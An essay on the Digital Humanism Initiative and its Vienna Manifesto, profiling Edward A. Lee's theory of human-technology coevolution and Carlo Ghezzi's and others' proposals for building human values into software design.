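# Core figures of the Digital Humanism Initiative: Edward A. Lee, Carlo Ghezzi, Erich Prem and others

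## The Vienna Manifesto and the people behind it

Digital humanism is the view that societies should study digital technology and shape it to serve people, democracy and human rights. The Digital Humanism Initiative, an international network run from TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), a short statement of principles that followed in May. Six of its prominent members, Edward A. Lee, Carlo Ghezzi, Julia Neidhardt, Erich Prem, Moshe Vardi and George Metakides, sit on its steering committee. They share its aim but disagree about how far people can steer technology and where that steering has to happen.

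The name "digital humanism" comes from *Digitaler Humanismus*, a 2018 book by the Munich philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), by Werthner, Prem and colleagues, explains this origin and distinguishes digital humanism from the digital humanities, in which scholars use digital methods to study culture. Digital humanists want to change digital practice itself, including research and product development.

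Werthner and colleagues trace the "humanism" in "digital humanism" to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, and they acknowledge two objections to it. The first is that the old humanist ideal of education has been charged by critics with supporting a belief in European cultural supremacy. The second is that anyone who puts "the human" at the centre has to say which humans, and which of their traits, are meant. They reply to the first that digital humanism has no colonial mission and criticises colonial tendencies in present technology, which is more an assurance about intentions than an argument. They leave the second objection open.

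A textbook chapter on philosophical foundations, in Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues' *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), gives a tighter definition. It defines digital humanism as an ethics based on human authorship, the idea that people act freely and for reasons, and are therefore responsible for what they do. On this basis it rejects the views that humans are machines and that machines are like humans. In practice, this means that nobody should assign responsibility to an AI system or let one make ethical decisions. A person could sign the manifesto without accepting all of this, and the 2022 volume's editors say that the field is still building its theory.

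### From workshop to manifesto

Hannes Werthner, then dean of TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics, was the main organiser of the workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Summary* reports more than 100 attendees from universities, government, industry and civil society, and twelve invited speakers. Four of the six figures were already involved. The Initiative's *Program* lists Lee as moderator of the opening session, on the history and impact of information technology, and Ghezzi as moderator of the last, on "issues and answers". Vardi spoke about automation and work. TU Wien's *Support the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism!* lists Neidhardt as one of five local organisers.

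In the final hour Vardi and Werthner led a discussion of a "Vienna Declaration", the name used in the programme. The participants then finished the text together online over the following weeks. *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2019), a TU Wien news item of 8 April, described the manifesto as already published, but the final text is dated May 2019, so Vitt was presumably writing about a draft.

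According to the Digital Humanism Initiative, the participants left convinced that they could influence the future of technology and so of society. Some remarks Vitt recorded are more guarded. Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and technology and a former president of the European Research Council, spoke of a co-evolution between humans and machines and of learning to "navigate" growing complexity, a smaller ambition than steering it. James Larus, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, thought that "pleas for restraint and ethics might have little weight in the commercial race". Both nonetheless appear among the manifesto's authors.

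### What the manifesto demands

The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that "the system is failing". It then lists concerns, including the monopolisation of the Web, extremism spread through social media, and surveillance, and sets out eleven principles. More than 1,000 people have signed it. Five of the demands matter most for what the six figures later argued.

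One of the principles in the Vienna Manifesto calls for regulation. Laws, drawn up after broad public debate, should secure accurate predictions, fairness and equality, accountability, and transparency of programs and algorithms. The manifesto does not rank these goals, although they can conflict, for instance when the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain.

The Vienna Manifesto also calls on regulators to act against technology monopolies. It argues that concentrated market power stifles innovation, so regulators have to restore competition, and that governments "should not leave all decisions to markets". It names no company and proposes no remedy, so both people who favour breaking firms up and people who would only make them open their systems to rivals could sign it.

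The manifesto's strictest demand is that humans continue to make, and answer for, decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights. Under the manifesto, automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it". Read literally, this requires more than a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can overrule an automated decision. A bank clerk who can overrule a credit-scoring program but almost never does fits that description, yet it's hard to maintain that the clerk is making the decisions. The manifesto gives no test for which decisions the rule covers, and it could cover a great many, since a refused loan or a deleted post may affect somebody's rights.

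The Vienna Manifesto also tells practitioners that everyone who builds or runs information technology shares responsibility for its effects and needs to understand that "no technology is neutral". It argues earlier that technologies result from choices, some deliberate and some not, and so carry the values and economic interests of the people who make those choices. Many of the choices are then hidden in software. If this is right, engineers cannot leave the ethics to someone else and only write the code.

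Last, the Vienna Manifesto calls for curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and for schools to teach computing and its social effects as early as possible. A network of professors can meet this demand by itself more easily than the others, and this network has done a good deal to meet it. TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*, an overview of the university's work in the field, lists a master's course that followed the workshop, summer schools since 2022, and a doctoral college that three Vienna universities launched in 2024 with the city and a local science fund.

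The manifesto's wording differs slightly between versions. The version that Werthner and colleagues printed in 2022 has a sentence under the principle on privacy and free speech to the effect that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to protect both better. The text on the initiative's website lacks this sentence, which is the most direct demand in the manifesto for a change to existing products.

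Two other sentences, present in both versions, are hard to reconcile. The first is "Today, we experience the co-evolution of technology and humankind." The second, three paragraphs later, demands that people shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". If technology and humankind coevolve, each changes the other, so people cannot stop technology from changing them. The most charitable reading is that the first sentence is a description and the second an exhortation. On this reading, technology will change people whatever they do, but they should have more say in how. The manifesto's definition of digital humanism gives this some support, since it describes something that "influences" the interplay of technology and humankind, which is a weaker claim than shaping it.

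It is also possible that most of the authors meant nothing very precise by "co-evolution". At the workshop, the word referred to the whole relationship between computing and society and did not imply a theory of variation and selection. But Lee, the second listed author, does have such a theory. He holds that technology and human culture literally evolve together, which leaves people much less scope to do what the manifesto urges.

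### Six members, and the sense in which they are founders

Lee is an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked for about forty years on embedded software, the programs inside physical machines, and has more recently written books on the philosophy of technology. Ghezzi, an emeritus professor at the Politecnico di Milano, specializes in software engineering, the study of how to specify, build and check large programs, and has chaired the university's ethics committee. Neidhardt, a computer scientist at TU Wien, works on recommender systems, software that predicts what a user will want and ranks items accordingly. Neidhardt has co-held the university's UNESCO Chair on Digital Humanism with the computer scientist Peter Knees since 2023.

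Prem runs eutema, a Vienna firm that advises on research and innovation strategy, and has researched artificial intelligence and epistemology. Prem also heads the Austrian association for the promotion of digital humanism and coordinates an EU project on the subject. Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas. Vardi's 2019 talk was about whether new jobs will make up for those that automation removes, and Vitt recorded the answer as "Nobody knows." Metakides works on European technology policy as president of the Digital Enlightenment Forum and is a visiting professor at the University of Southampton. In March 2023, Metakides and Nowotny presented the initiative's statement on ChatGPT, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights*.

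Lee, Vardi, Ghezzi and Neidhardt are founders in the strict sense, since they are among the manifesto's 32 listed authors. Prem and Metakides are better described as early leading members. They are not listed as authors and were not on the 2019 programme, though they may have been in the audience. By 2020 both were speaking at the second workshop, as the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Speakers* shows, and Metakides's forum helped to organise it.

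According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Committee*, all six belong to the 38-member steering committee, chaired by TU Wien computer scientist Stefan Woltran. TU Wien's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning runs the initiative day to day. Of the six, only Neidhardt is also on the eight-person management team, whose members are all at TU Wien. Belonging to so large a committee does not commit anyone to a common theory, and no one member's books represent the initiative's position.

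The two edited books come closest to a joint position, though a loose one. Werthner, Prem, Lee and Ghezzi edited *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, which came out online in November 2021 but is dated 2022. They wanted variety and invited colleagues to write short pieces in any form. They received 46 contributions from 60 people and sorted them into eleven parts, running from AI and control to platform power and geopolitics. In the preface they write that digitalisation needs interference and ask who "will be the agent of change", but answer only that it is up to "the citizens of the world".

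*Introduction to Digital Humanism* followed in November 2023, with a 2024 copyright date. Its seven editors included Ghezzi, Prem, Werthner and Nida-Rümelin. It is a textbook, and each chapter has questions for students and an annotated reading list. One part covers the philosophical and historical background, another covers problems in present systems, such as the control of AI, and the last covers wider social issues, such as platform power. The editors aim for a digital future "determined through human agency". In March 2026 the Digital Humanism Initiative held an event to celebrate the book's millionth download. The book is free, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people read it or teach from it.

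### The Center for Digital Humanism Vienna

The initiative had no research centre of its own for its first seven years. On 24 June 2026, at the opening of that year's Digital Humanism Conference, which Prem chaired, TU Wien, the University of Vienna, WU Vienna (the city's university of economics and business) and Central European University announced that they would set one up. They planned to register the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna as a joint limited company on 1 July and begin work in the autumn, according to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026). Knees, who co-wrote the manifesto, is the designated director. Central European University's press release, *CEU beteiligt sich am neuen Center for Digital Humanism Vienna* (APA-OTS, 2026), adds that Knees will have a deputy director and that a ten-year business plan is in place.

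The centre will be modest in size. News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026) puts the staff at 15 to 20 people once it is fully running. The City of Vienna, two federal ministries and the four universities are to provide the basic funding, for which News.at gives no sum. The centre is also supposed to win grants and contracts worth about €1 million a year at first, and later €2.5 to 3 million. These are the founders' own targets, and there are no results yet to check them against. They look reasonable for the coordinating office the founders have in mind. Researchers will stay at their own universities, while the centre designs joint projects, advises politicians and officials, and publishes positions on technology and regulation, according to the conference's press release, APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026).

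It is unclear whether the centre has started work. TU Wien Informatics counts its founding among the milestones of 2026 but describes the centre as still "taking shape", and the Digital Humanism Initiative's calendar, which runs to October 2026, lists no opening.

At the June announcement, Prem said the conference's message was "technology is not fate". According to News.at, he added that it could become fate if people give in to the extreme convenience that many AI applications promise.

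## Edward A. Lee: technology and people evolve together

Lee's book *The Coevolution: The Entwined Futures of Humans and Machines* (2020) argues that people have much less control over technology than they think. For most of his career, Lee believed that the programs he wrote were his own creations. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), a short online presentation of the book, he compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries and forgetting the farmers, the roads and the person who packed the bag. He uses the term "digital creationism" for the mistaken belief that technology results from deliberate top-down design, with a human creator deciding every aspect of it. He argues instead that technology and human culture coevolve, changing each other through variation and selection.

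### How the argument runs

Lee's favourite illustration comes from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy every boat from another and contribute only the changes, some of which are bad. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Alain concluded that the sea fashions the boats, since it determines which designs survive.

In software, the changes come from programmers. Lee said in a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, that hardly any programmers start from scratch. They combine code from libraries, the code-sharing site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with a little of their own. Lee compares this to a virus that splices DNA from one bacterium into another. New programs inherit the reused chunks of code, which he calls the "codeome", from older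 ones, much as organisms inherit genes. Programs then undergo selection. Most end up in an archive and never run again, but a few spread, and some of their code ends up in the libraries and tools people use to write the next programs.

Users do much of the selecting. In *Are We In Control?*, slides for a summer school in Vienna, Lee (2022) calls them the "sea" that technology navigates and adds that technology shapes this sea. Unlike Alain's boats, which did not change the Atlantic, software changes the people who select it, so the two coevolve.

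Lee's strongest example is programming tools. They suggest code, catch errors and show programmers how to do things, and Lee says they have made him far more productive than he was ten years earlier. He remarks that machines already teach humans to program, even as people worry that machines will learn to program. Programmers built these tools using earlier ones, so each generation of software shapes the people who write the next.

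Facebook is the more contentious case. Lee says that thousands of programs did similar things and most died out. The survivors were the ones that propagated best, and getting people addicted is a very effective way to propagate. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so perhaps teenagers shaped it more than engineers did. This is plausible, but Lee doesn't compare Facebook with its failed rivals to check that it was more addictive.

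### The quarrel with Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that human minds and cultures evolved, partly through the spread of memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas and practices that people copy from one another. But Dennett treated software as a product of "top-down intelligent design". His examples included an elevator controller, in which an engineer has provided for every contingency, and the Internet, which the Pentagon's research agency ARPA built for a purpose.

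Lee replied in a 2018 viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, "Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?" He points out that an elevator controller is a simple program, and that nobody designed Wikipedia or a banking system from the top down. ARPA paid for a few of the Internet's protocols, which came out of many failed experiments, but it had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube.

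Lee calls much of modern software a mix of design and evolution. The website for his 2017 book, *Plato and the Nerd*, explains that programmers do partly design and partly "husbandry", like a farmer breeding animals. Design can play a large part, as it does in computer chips. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) also attributes all technology to trial and error, but it describes engineers deliberately shaping a computer at every level, from the materials in a transistor to the logic of the circuits.

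So the disagreement with Dennett is about proportions, and Lee's own estimate has varied. In the April 2020 abstract of *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, Lee gave natural selection "at least as big a role" as design, allowing for a typing error in the text. That was a moderate claim, and his next one was much stronger.

### From "We never had control" to "not really"

In *Are We Losing Control?*, his contribution to the 2022 volume *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, Lee answers no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He argues that "we" can't mean humanity, because 7.8 billion people don't jointly control anything. "Control" suggests steering a car along known roads, but every turn that people take with technology changes the map. People can still nudge technology, and he writes that even a supertanker changes course under gentle nudges.

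In the 2023 textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, Lee asks whether we are in control and answers "not really". He keeps the supertanker and most of his earlier arguments, so he has softened his wording more than changed his mind. The main addition is ChatGPT. Lee reasons that if engineers had designed it from the top down, it should have done what they expected, but its command of language surprised even the experts. He adds that developers of language models tried many variants and discarded the ones that didn't work, much as the sea does with boats.

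ChatGPT is meant to be a counterexample to digital creationism, and it works well against the strict version of that belief. It is weaker evidence that developers lack control. A drug company can be surprised by what a compound does and still decide whether to sell it. OpenAI didn't foresee everything its model could do, but it chose to train and release it. The researchers also used their own tests to discard failed variants, which makes them more like breeders than like boat builders who depend on the sea to test their boats.

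### Are the programs alive?

In his summary for Rorotoko, Lee said he expected the book's most controversial idea to be that digital technology resembles a new form of life. Life, he argues, is a process and not a substance. Wikipedia, for example, has run as a continuous process since 2001. It responds to signals from outside, consumes electricity, keeps its internal temperature stable through air conditioning, and repairs itself by detecting vandalism. None of its original servers remain, just as a human body replaces its cells. Other wikis have inherited its traits.

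Lee also gives counterarguments, and he says that chapters 2 and 7 of the book "disagree with each other". In chapter 2 he collects the resemblances, and in chapter 7 he argues that machines will never be like us because they are made of the wrong stuff. People can copy a program perfectly and send it across the world at the speed of light, which no organism can match. Programs also lack bodies, and Lee follows psychologists who hold that thinking arises from a brain's interaction with its surroundings. He regards the belief that the brain is a digital computer as a faith backed by weak evidence. He does not grant living machines rights or agency.

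His recent talks have mostly developed this second line. In the abstract of his 2026 keynote, in AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers*, he argues that the real world contains information that no digital representation can hold, and that even a robot may have to get on a bicycle to learn to ride one. TU Dortmund's *Berkeley Professor Discusses Sentience of AI* reports that he said in an undated lecture that an AI acting in the physical world could develop self-awareness, but that humans could never know this objectively.

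The sociologist Tanja Kubes (2024), in *Homo ex machina*, a review of a German translation of the book's last two chapters, thinks Lee means the biology entirely seriously and not as metaphor. That seems right about evolution, a term Lee said in 2018 he was using "in a true Darwinian sense". It's less clear about life, because in the 2020 interview he called living digital beings "a metaphor" and warned against pushing the analogy too far. His argument about control doesn't require machines to be alive, since viruses evolve even though biologists dispute whether they are alive.

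### Does technology meet Darwin's conditions?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences that cause some variants to leave more copies than others. Software has all three, and its inheritance is unusually faithful because programmers copy code exactly. Memes are getting easier to copy too. *Cognition spaces* (2026) points out that for most of history they could exist only in human minds and institutions, while language models now copy and recombine them quickly and easily.

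Coevolution is a more demanding concept, which Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Summary*, from a biology textbook, defines as reciprocal evolutionary change in two or more species resulting from their interaction. The summary also notes that matching family trees don't necessarily show coevolution. Lee's second party is human culture, but in the 2018 viewpoint he wrote that talk of memes evolving is "more of an analogy" than a direct application of the theory. So by his own account, one half of the pair evolves only by analogy. Coevolution would also require that Facebook and its users each changed because of the other. Lee makes such mutual influence plausible for programming tools but mostly asserts it for Facebook.

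Another objection is that engineers often foresee where their changes will lead, whereas mutation involves no foresight. Lee replies that biologists have found mutation to be less random than people once thought, since viruses move genes between microbes and whole cells absorb one another. He also argues that evolution is still evolution when something "facilitates" it. For example, according to one theory, the first eyes made predation possible and set off the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new species some 540 million years ago.

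The example of eyes doesn't quite answer the objection, which was about where variants come from, because predators affect which variants survive. Husbandry is a better comparison, but it doesn't support Lee as much as he needs. Dogs and wheat evolved under selection by people, and the breeders got much of what they wanted. Technology could therefore evolve in exactly Darwin's sense and still be under substantial human control, depending on who does the selecting. In Lee's own account of the browser wars, Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows free of charge from about 1995 in a deliberate attempt to eliminate its rivals. For a while, then, one company did much of the selecting among browsers.

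Lee could answer that nobody can close off the Internet the way a breeder closes off a herd. Microsoft won that contest but later lost the browser market. This seems to me the best defence of his view, but it supports only the weaker claim that nobody controls technology for long, not "We never had control".

### Nudges, and the quarrel with the manifesto

Lee argues that if technology coevolves with people, governments have been regulating the wrong thing. Digital creationism implies regulating the people who make and sell technology. Coevolution also allows governments to regulate how technology is used, and to use incentives and penalties to nudge both the technology and the culture around it. One can intervene at any point in a feedback loop, so educating the public may work as well as regulating producers. In Lee's example, businesses pay Niantic, the maker of the phone game Pokémon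 GO, to place a Pokémon nearby and draw in customers. Players who knew this might view Niantic's claim to carry no advertising differently. Lee also suggests stronger laws on libel and hate speech.

Lee doubts most of the usual remedies. Privacy laws have produced small print and annoying pop-ups. Breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by "accelerating mutations". Keeping a human in the loop doesn't necessarily help, because machines are good at influencing human decisions. And teaching ethics to engineers, which Carlo Ghezzi favours, wouldn't prevent bad outcomes even if every engineer then behaved well.

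Several of these doubts conflict with the manifesto that Lee co-wrote. Most clearly, the manifesto demands that people, not automated systems, make decisions affecting human rights, while Lee thinks that the machine may already have steered the person who decides. The manifesto also calls for restoring competition, but any remedy that works would bring in more competitors and so, on Lee's theory, more mutations. Its aim of keeping technology from shaping people conflicts with the idea of coevolution itself. The conflict over ethics teaching is milder, since the manifesto never says that responsible engineers are enough, and there is no conflict over combining engineering with the humanities.

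Lee didn't change his mind after signing, since the 2018 viewpoint already contains the theory. He probably shared the manifesto's aims and tolerated its optimism about means, as people often do when a text has many authors. His colleagues have also tolerated the difference. In their foreword to Lee's *Co-Evolution* (2023), the German translation that Kubes reviewed, Hannes Werthner and Ludger Hagedorn praise the essay and also insist that technical progress is not technically or economically determined. Lee can agree with that, because evolution is unpredictable. He would find it harder to agree with *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025), which affirms that humanity has the capacity to shape digital transformation and treats "co-evolution" between technology and institutions as a policy to adopt.

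Lee has sometimes sounded less fatalistic. In *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*, an interview with Steffen recorded at a 2023 conference, he repeats that control over technology's path is largely an illusion. But a few answers later he says that "any powerful technology requires societal control and regulation", and that nobody knows how to do this for AI. Kubes complains that Lee doesn't say how to steer technology in practice. That is a little harsh given the measures above, but Lee never says how strong a nudge has to be or how anyone could tell that it had worked.

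### Does the thesis let firms off?

Lee writes that if technology and people coevolve, bad outcomes result from a technology's "procreative prowess", and Facebook's users share the blame for distorted elections with Mark Zuckerberg. If users had been happy to pay for social networking, an entirely different design might have emerged.

A company could use this argument to avoid blame. Selection can explain why an addictive product beat its rivals even if nobody set out to make it addictive. But once a company has measured a feature's addictive effect and kept it anyway, the feature survives because of that decision. Users are also much less able to act than companies are. Facebook's managers could have offered a paid version, but one user's willingness to pay would not have produced it.

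Lee can fairly reply that sharing blame doesn't cancel anyone's part in it, and that he proposes penalties as well as incentives. He also said in the 2020 interview that the really scary outcomes will come from people deliberately deciding to build destructive technology. I think that's sensible, but it fits digital creationism better than his own theory. His theory lacks a way to divide responsibility according to how much power each party had over the selection.

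### Has privacy law failed?

Lee offers little evidence that privacy laws have done "little to protect our privacy". *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, examines what happened after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It uses data from a company that tracks consumers across online travel sites, and compares places where the law applied with places where it didn't. The law reduced the number of consumers the company observed by 12.5%. But the company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers on average, which made up for part of the loss.

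In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. Small suppliers lost the most, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

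Lee is partly right. The industry adapted quickly and the largest firms came out relatively stronger, which is the kind of side effect he would predict. But the law reduced tracking, and some people refuse it when they get a real chance, contrary to his view that users will give up their privacy even after a warning. Both studies measure tracking in the law's early period, so they don't show whether people's privacy is better protected today.

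Lee's explanation of why privacy laws fail is less convincing than his complaint that they do. He says they try to change only the behaviour of companies and engineers, but a consent pop-up leaves the decision to the user. If pop-ups don't work, that is at least as much a reason not to rely on users, which Lee wants to do more. And the one lasting effect was in the part of the industry under the most scrutiny.

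### Do machines steer their supervisors?

Lee's evidence that machines steer people comes from advertising, elections and Pokémon GO. His 2022 slides describe a loop in which systems that profit from predicting clicks make people more predictable. None of these examples involves professionals whose job is to check a machine.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, provides better evidence for his conclusion. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

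That's a large effect, and no system was trying to manipulate anyone. A law that merely requires a human signature would not have caught most of those errors. But experience more than doubled the share of scans the radiologists got right despite bad advice, so the quality of supervision can vary a lot, and training and working conditions can presumably improve it. Lee's "does not necessarily help" is correct. When he asks rhetorically how a human whom a machine effectively controls could restrain an autonomous weapon, he assumes the worst case.

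### One organism?

Lee thinks people and machines may be nearing "obligate symbiosis", in which neither can live without the other. For now he compares computers to gut bacteria, which are much simpler than their hosts but very dangerous to lose. He expects the partnership to deepen and wants people to treat its failures as illnesses rather than as an invasion.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since gone further. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their September 2025 opinion piece in PNAS, in which they suggest that humans and AI could merge into a single unit on which selection acts. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe came to live inside another and the two became one organism. Humans might end up as components of an entity that AI coordinates. This is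 a hypothesis about the future, and such collectives would have to reproduce and compete as wholes for selection to act on them, which is a much stronger condition than people depending on their phones. Rainey and Hochberg also want research on past transitions so that humans can steer this one and keep their agency.

The prospect is awkward for a movement with "humanism" in its name. Kubes notes that Lee reaches much the same position as post-humanism, the family of philosophies that deny that the human being is a fixed, separate and central subject. Kubes regrets that Lee cites practically none of its authors, such as Donna Haraway or Bruno Latour, but is pleased that an engineer reached this position independently.

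Lee still approaches what to do next as an engineer. The abstract of his September 2025 talk, IPN's *Certainty or Intelligence* (2025), suggests that putting AI into physical systems such as robots may be fundamentally incompatible with the certainty engineers traditionally seek, and raises the question of how to get the advantages of intelligence "with acceptable risk". Someone must decide what risk is acceptable and be able to keep a system within it, which is more control than Lee granted people in his 2022 essay.

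## Carlo Ghezzi and Julia Neidhardt: human values in software design

Carlo Ghezzi thinks too few people have a say in the rules of the digital world. In *Verso un nuovo umanesimo digitale* (2022), a paper for the Istituto Lombardo, an academy in Milan, he argues that these rules are the direct or indirect product of the people who govern technology's development. That is close to what Lee calls digital creationism. But Ghezzi also thinks engineers often don't know how their work affects society, and he mostly proposes ways to change that.

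### Software as law

Ghezzi starts from the industrial revolution, which freed many people from heavy labour but tied many of them to the rhythm of machines. He thinks the digital revolution is more disruptive because of its speed, breadth and depth. Industrial change took about two centuries to work through society, while digital change took only a few decades, which leaves people less time to adapt. The Internet's forerunner linked four computers in 1969, and by June 2022 the Internet had almost 5.5 billion users. Digital technology has also entered every area of life, and Ghezzi believes it goes deep enough to change human nature itself, though he mostly asserts this last claim.

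Ghezzi attributes this breadth to the computer itself. Unlike a steam hammer, which only hammers, a computer is a universal machine that can carry out any procedure someone encodes for it. Networks then connected these machines, and new interfaces, from speech to implants in the nervous system, made the border between the physical and the digital harder to notice. Software is the last and most important component because it turns the universal machine into a particular one, such as a cash register or a heart monitor.

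This gives software a power that the jurist Lawrence Lessig summed up in 1999 as "code is law". While a legislature can forbid an act and punish those who commit it, a program can make the act impossible without anyone having voted on it. In Ghezzi's view, software increasingly determines what people can do, which rights they can exercise and how they deal with one another.

AI takes this further because it moves software from automating tasks to acting and deciding. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from past examples instead of a programmer writing them, so old injustices can pass into new decisions. Ghezzi's example is COMPAS, a program that American judges used to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. It predicted too high a risk for Black people. Large neural networks are also mostly opaque, so people may be subject to rules that nobody can read.

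Ghezzi's main case is Twitter. Its creators gave whoever controls the platform the power to remove any post or user, which looks like a technical choice. Its managers used that power to silence Donald Trump in January 2021. Ghezzi approves of the decision but doubts that a platform's owner should make it. Later events support him. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and let Trump back within a month. The code gave both managements the same power, and no public body had a say either time. But Ghezzi goes too far when he treats Twitter as above national sovereignty. States can order a platform to change its rules, and his own call for democratic control assumes that they can.

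### What engineers should know

In April 2025 Ghezzi applied this argument to his own profession in a Milan seminar. In the abstract, *Rethinking software engineering research and education in the light of digital humanism* (Politecnico di Milano, 2025), he calls software engineers "the demiurges who are creating a new cyber-physical world". The demiurge is the craftsman who makes the world in Plato's *Timaeus*. Ghezzi's description is a clear example of what Lee calls digital creationism, although Plato's craftsman shapes material that already exists, much as programmers do with inherited code.

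In the abstract, Ghezzi mainly asks whether engineers should care about the human values involved in what they build and about its possible future uses, whether they can do this by themselves, and what skills they would need. He doesn't seem to have published the talk as a paper, but he had already answered most of these questions in his 2022 paper. He argues there that engineers should care because their seemingly technical choices set rules for everyone else. They can't do it alone, because technical knowledge isn't enough to understand how a choice will affect people, society and the environment, so he wants universities to combine technical training with the humanities, economics and politics. He also wants schools, journalists and scientists to educate the public, since he thinks citizens and governments should choose the direction.

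Ghezzi is least specific about which values engineers must consider. The 2022 paper refers to universally recognised ethical values without listing them. In slides for a lecture at the University of Sannio, Ghezzi (2023) mentions democracy and inclusion. These general references give engineers little help when two values conflict, as free speech and protection from incitement did in Trump's case.

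Ghezzi wants engineers to anticipate harm instead of repairing it afterwards. He says that the people who designed systems to collect personal data, to make software more convenient, didn't realise that others could use the data to manipulate users. Better education would have helped only if somebody could have foreseen this at the time, and somebody probably could have, since advertisers had always wanted to influence people. Effects that appear only once millions of people use a product are much harder to foresee, and there Lee's objection that ethical engineers do not guarantee good outcomes is hard to answer. Ghezzi also offers no evidence that ethics courses change what engineers later do at work.

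Engineers who learn to see a problem may also find that nobody at their company is responsible for dealing with it. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Betz and Penzenstadler, 2025) therefore lists defining roles and assessing impacts, along with education, among the profession's challenges.

### When AI writes the code

Engineers now write less of the code themselves, which complicates the picture of the engineer as craftsman. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, argue that constructing code can no longer define software engineering. They would instead define it by specifying what a system should do, controlling its architecture and systematically verifying the result. On this view, engineers are still individually responsible, but for these tasks rather than for writing the code, much as a civil engineer who signs off a bridge is responsible for it without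 having built it.

Alexander Pretschner, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, made a related argument in an online lecture for the Digital Humanism Initiative. TU Wien's *Why GenAI Won't Replace Software Engineers* (2025) also lists Ghezzi as a speaker at the lecture. Pretschner holds that software embodies many trade-offs and that some human has to say which option they prefer. Customers also often discover what they want only while the system takes shape, so they can't give complete instructions at the start, which is a good reason for people to stay involved throughout. The point about trade-offs works better as a claim about who ought to choose than as a prediction, because a model that writes code will settle any trade-off its instructions leave open.

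Verification is the weak point. Reviewers who receive large amounts of plausible code are much like the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a program only if they have enough time to understand it and the authority to reject it. If the firm provides neither, it bears most of the responsibility.

### Turning values into requirements

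Engineers who mainly specify and check software need to write values into the specification so that someone can test for them. Software engineering was slow to work on this. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, a 2019 survey of research from 2015 to 2018, found much attention to security and privacy but very little to values such as social justice or protecting the environment.

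A more recent plan comes from researchers in L'Aquila, not from Ghezzi. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024) set out the challenges in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* in June, and Marco Autili joined them for a longer research roadmap in December. In the roadmap, Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) cite the Vienna Manifesto and ask engineers to consider six values alongside business goals and technology: well-being, accountability, privacy, human autonomy, transparency and fairness.

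One method they discuss starts with rules that other researchers call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural). Lawyers, nurses or other experts write the rules in ordinary language, and engineers translate them into formal logic so that software can check whether a system obeys them. The roadmap's example of a nursing-home robot shows how this might work. The robot brings medicine and should respect residents' dignity. That requirement is too vague to test, but engineers could test a rule that the robot must call a caregiver whenever a resident shows distress. The rule would cover only distress that the robot's sensors can detect, though, and a resident may feel humiliated without showing it.

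People also disagree about values, and designers can't know in advance which users will be present, so Autili and colleagues want systems to negotiate between those who are. For AI-generated code, they propose including the values in the prompt, which takes little effort but doesn't guarantee that the resulting program respects them. They admit that engineers still lack a clear body of knowledge about such requirements. They checked their research roadmap mainly against their own projects, and most of its methods remain to be developed.

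They report one case from practice. In December 2020 Apple introduced app store labels that describe what data each app collects, but these did little to discourage developers from collecting it. In April 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking people beyond the app, and the number of apps collecting data for tracking fell by a statistically significant amount. So a rule built into the operating system worked better than information for customers. However, a private company made that rule, and the same arrangement troubles Ghezzi in the case of Twitter.

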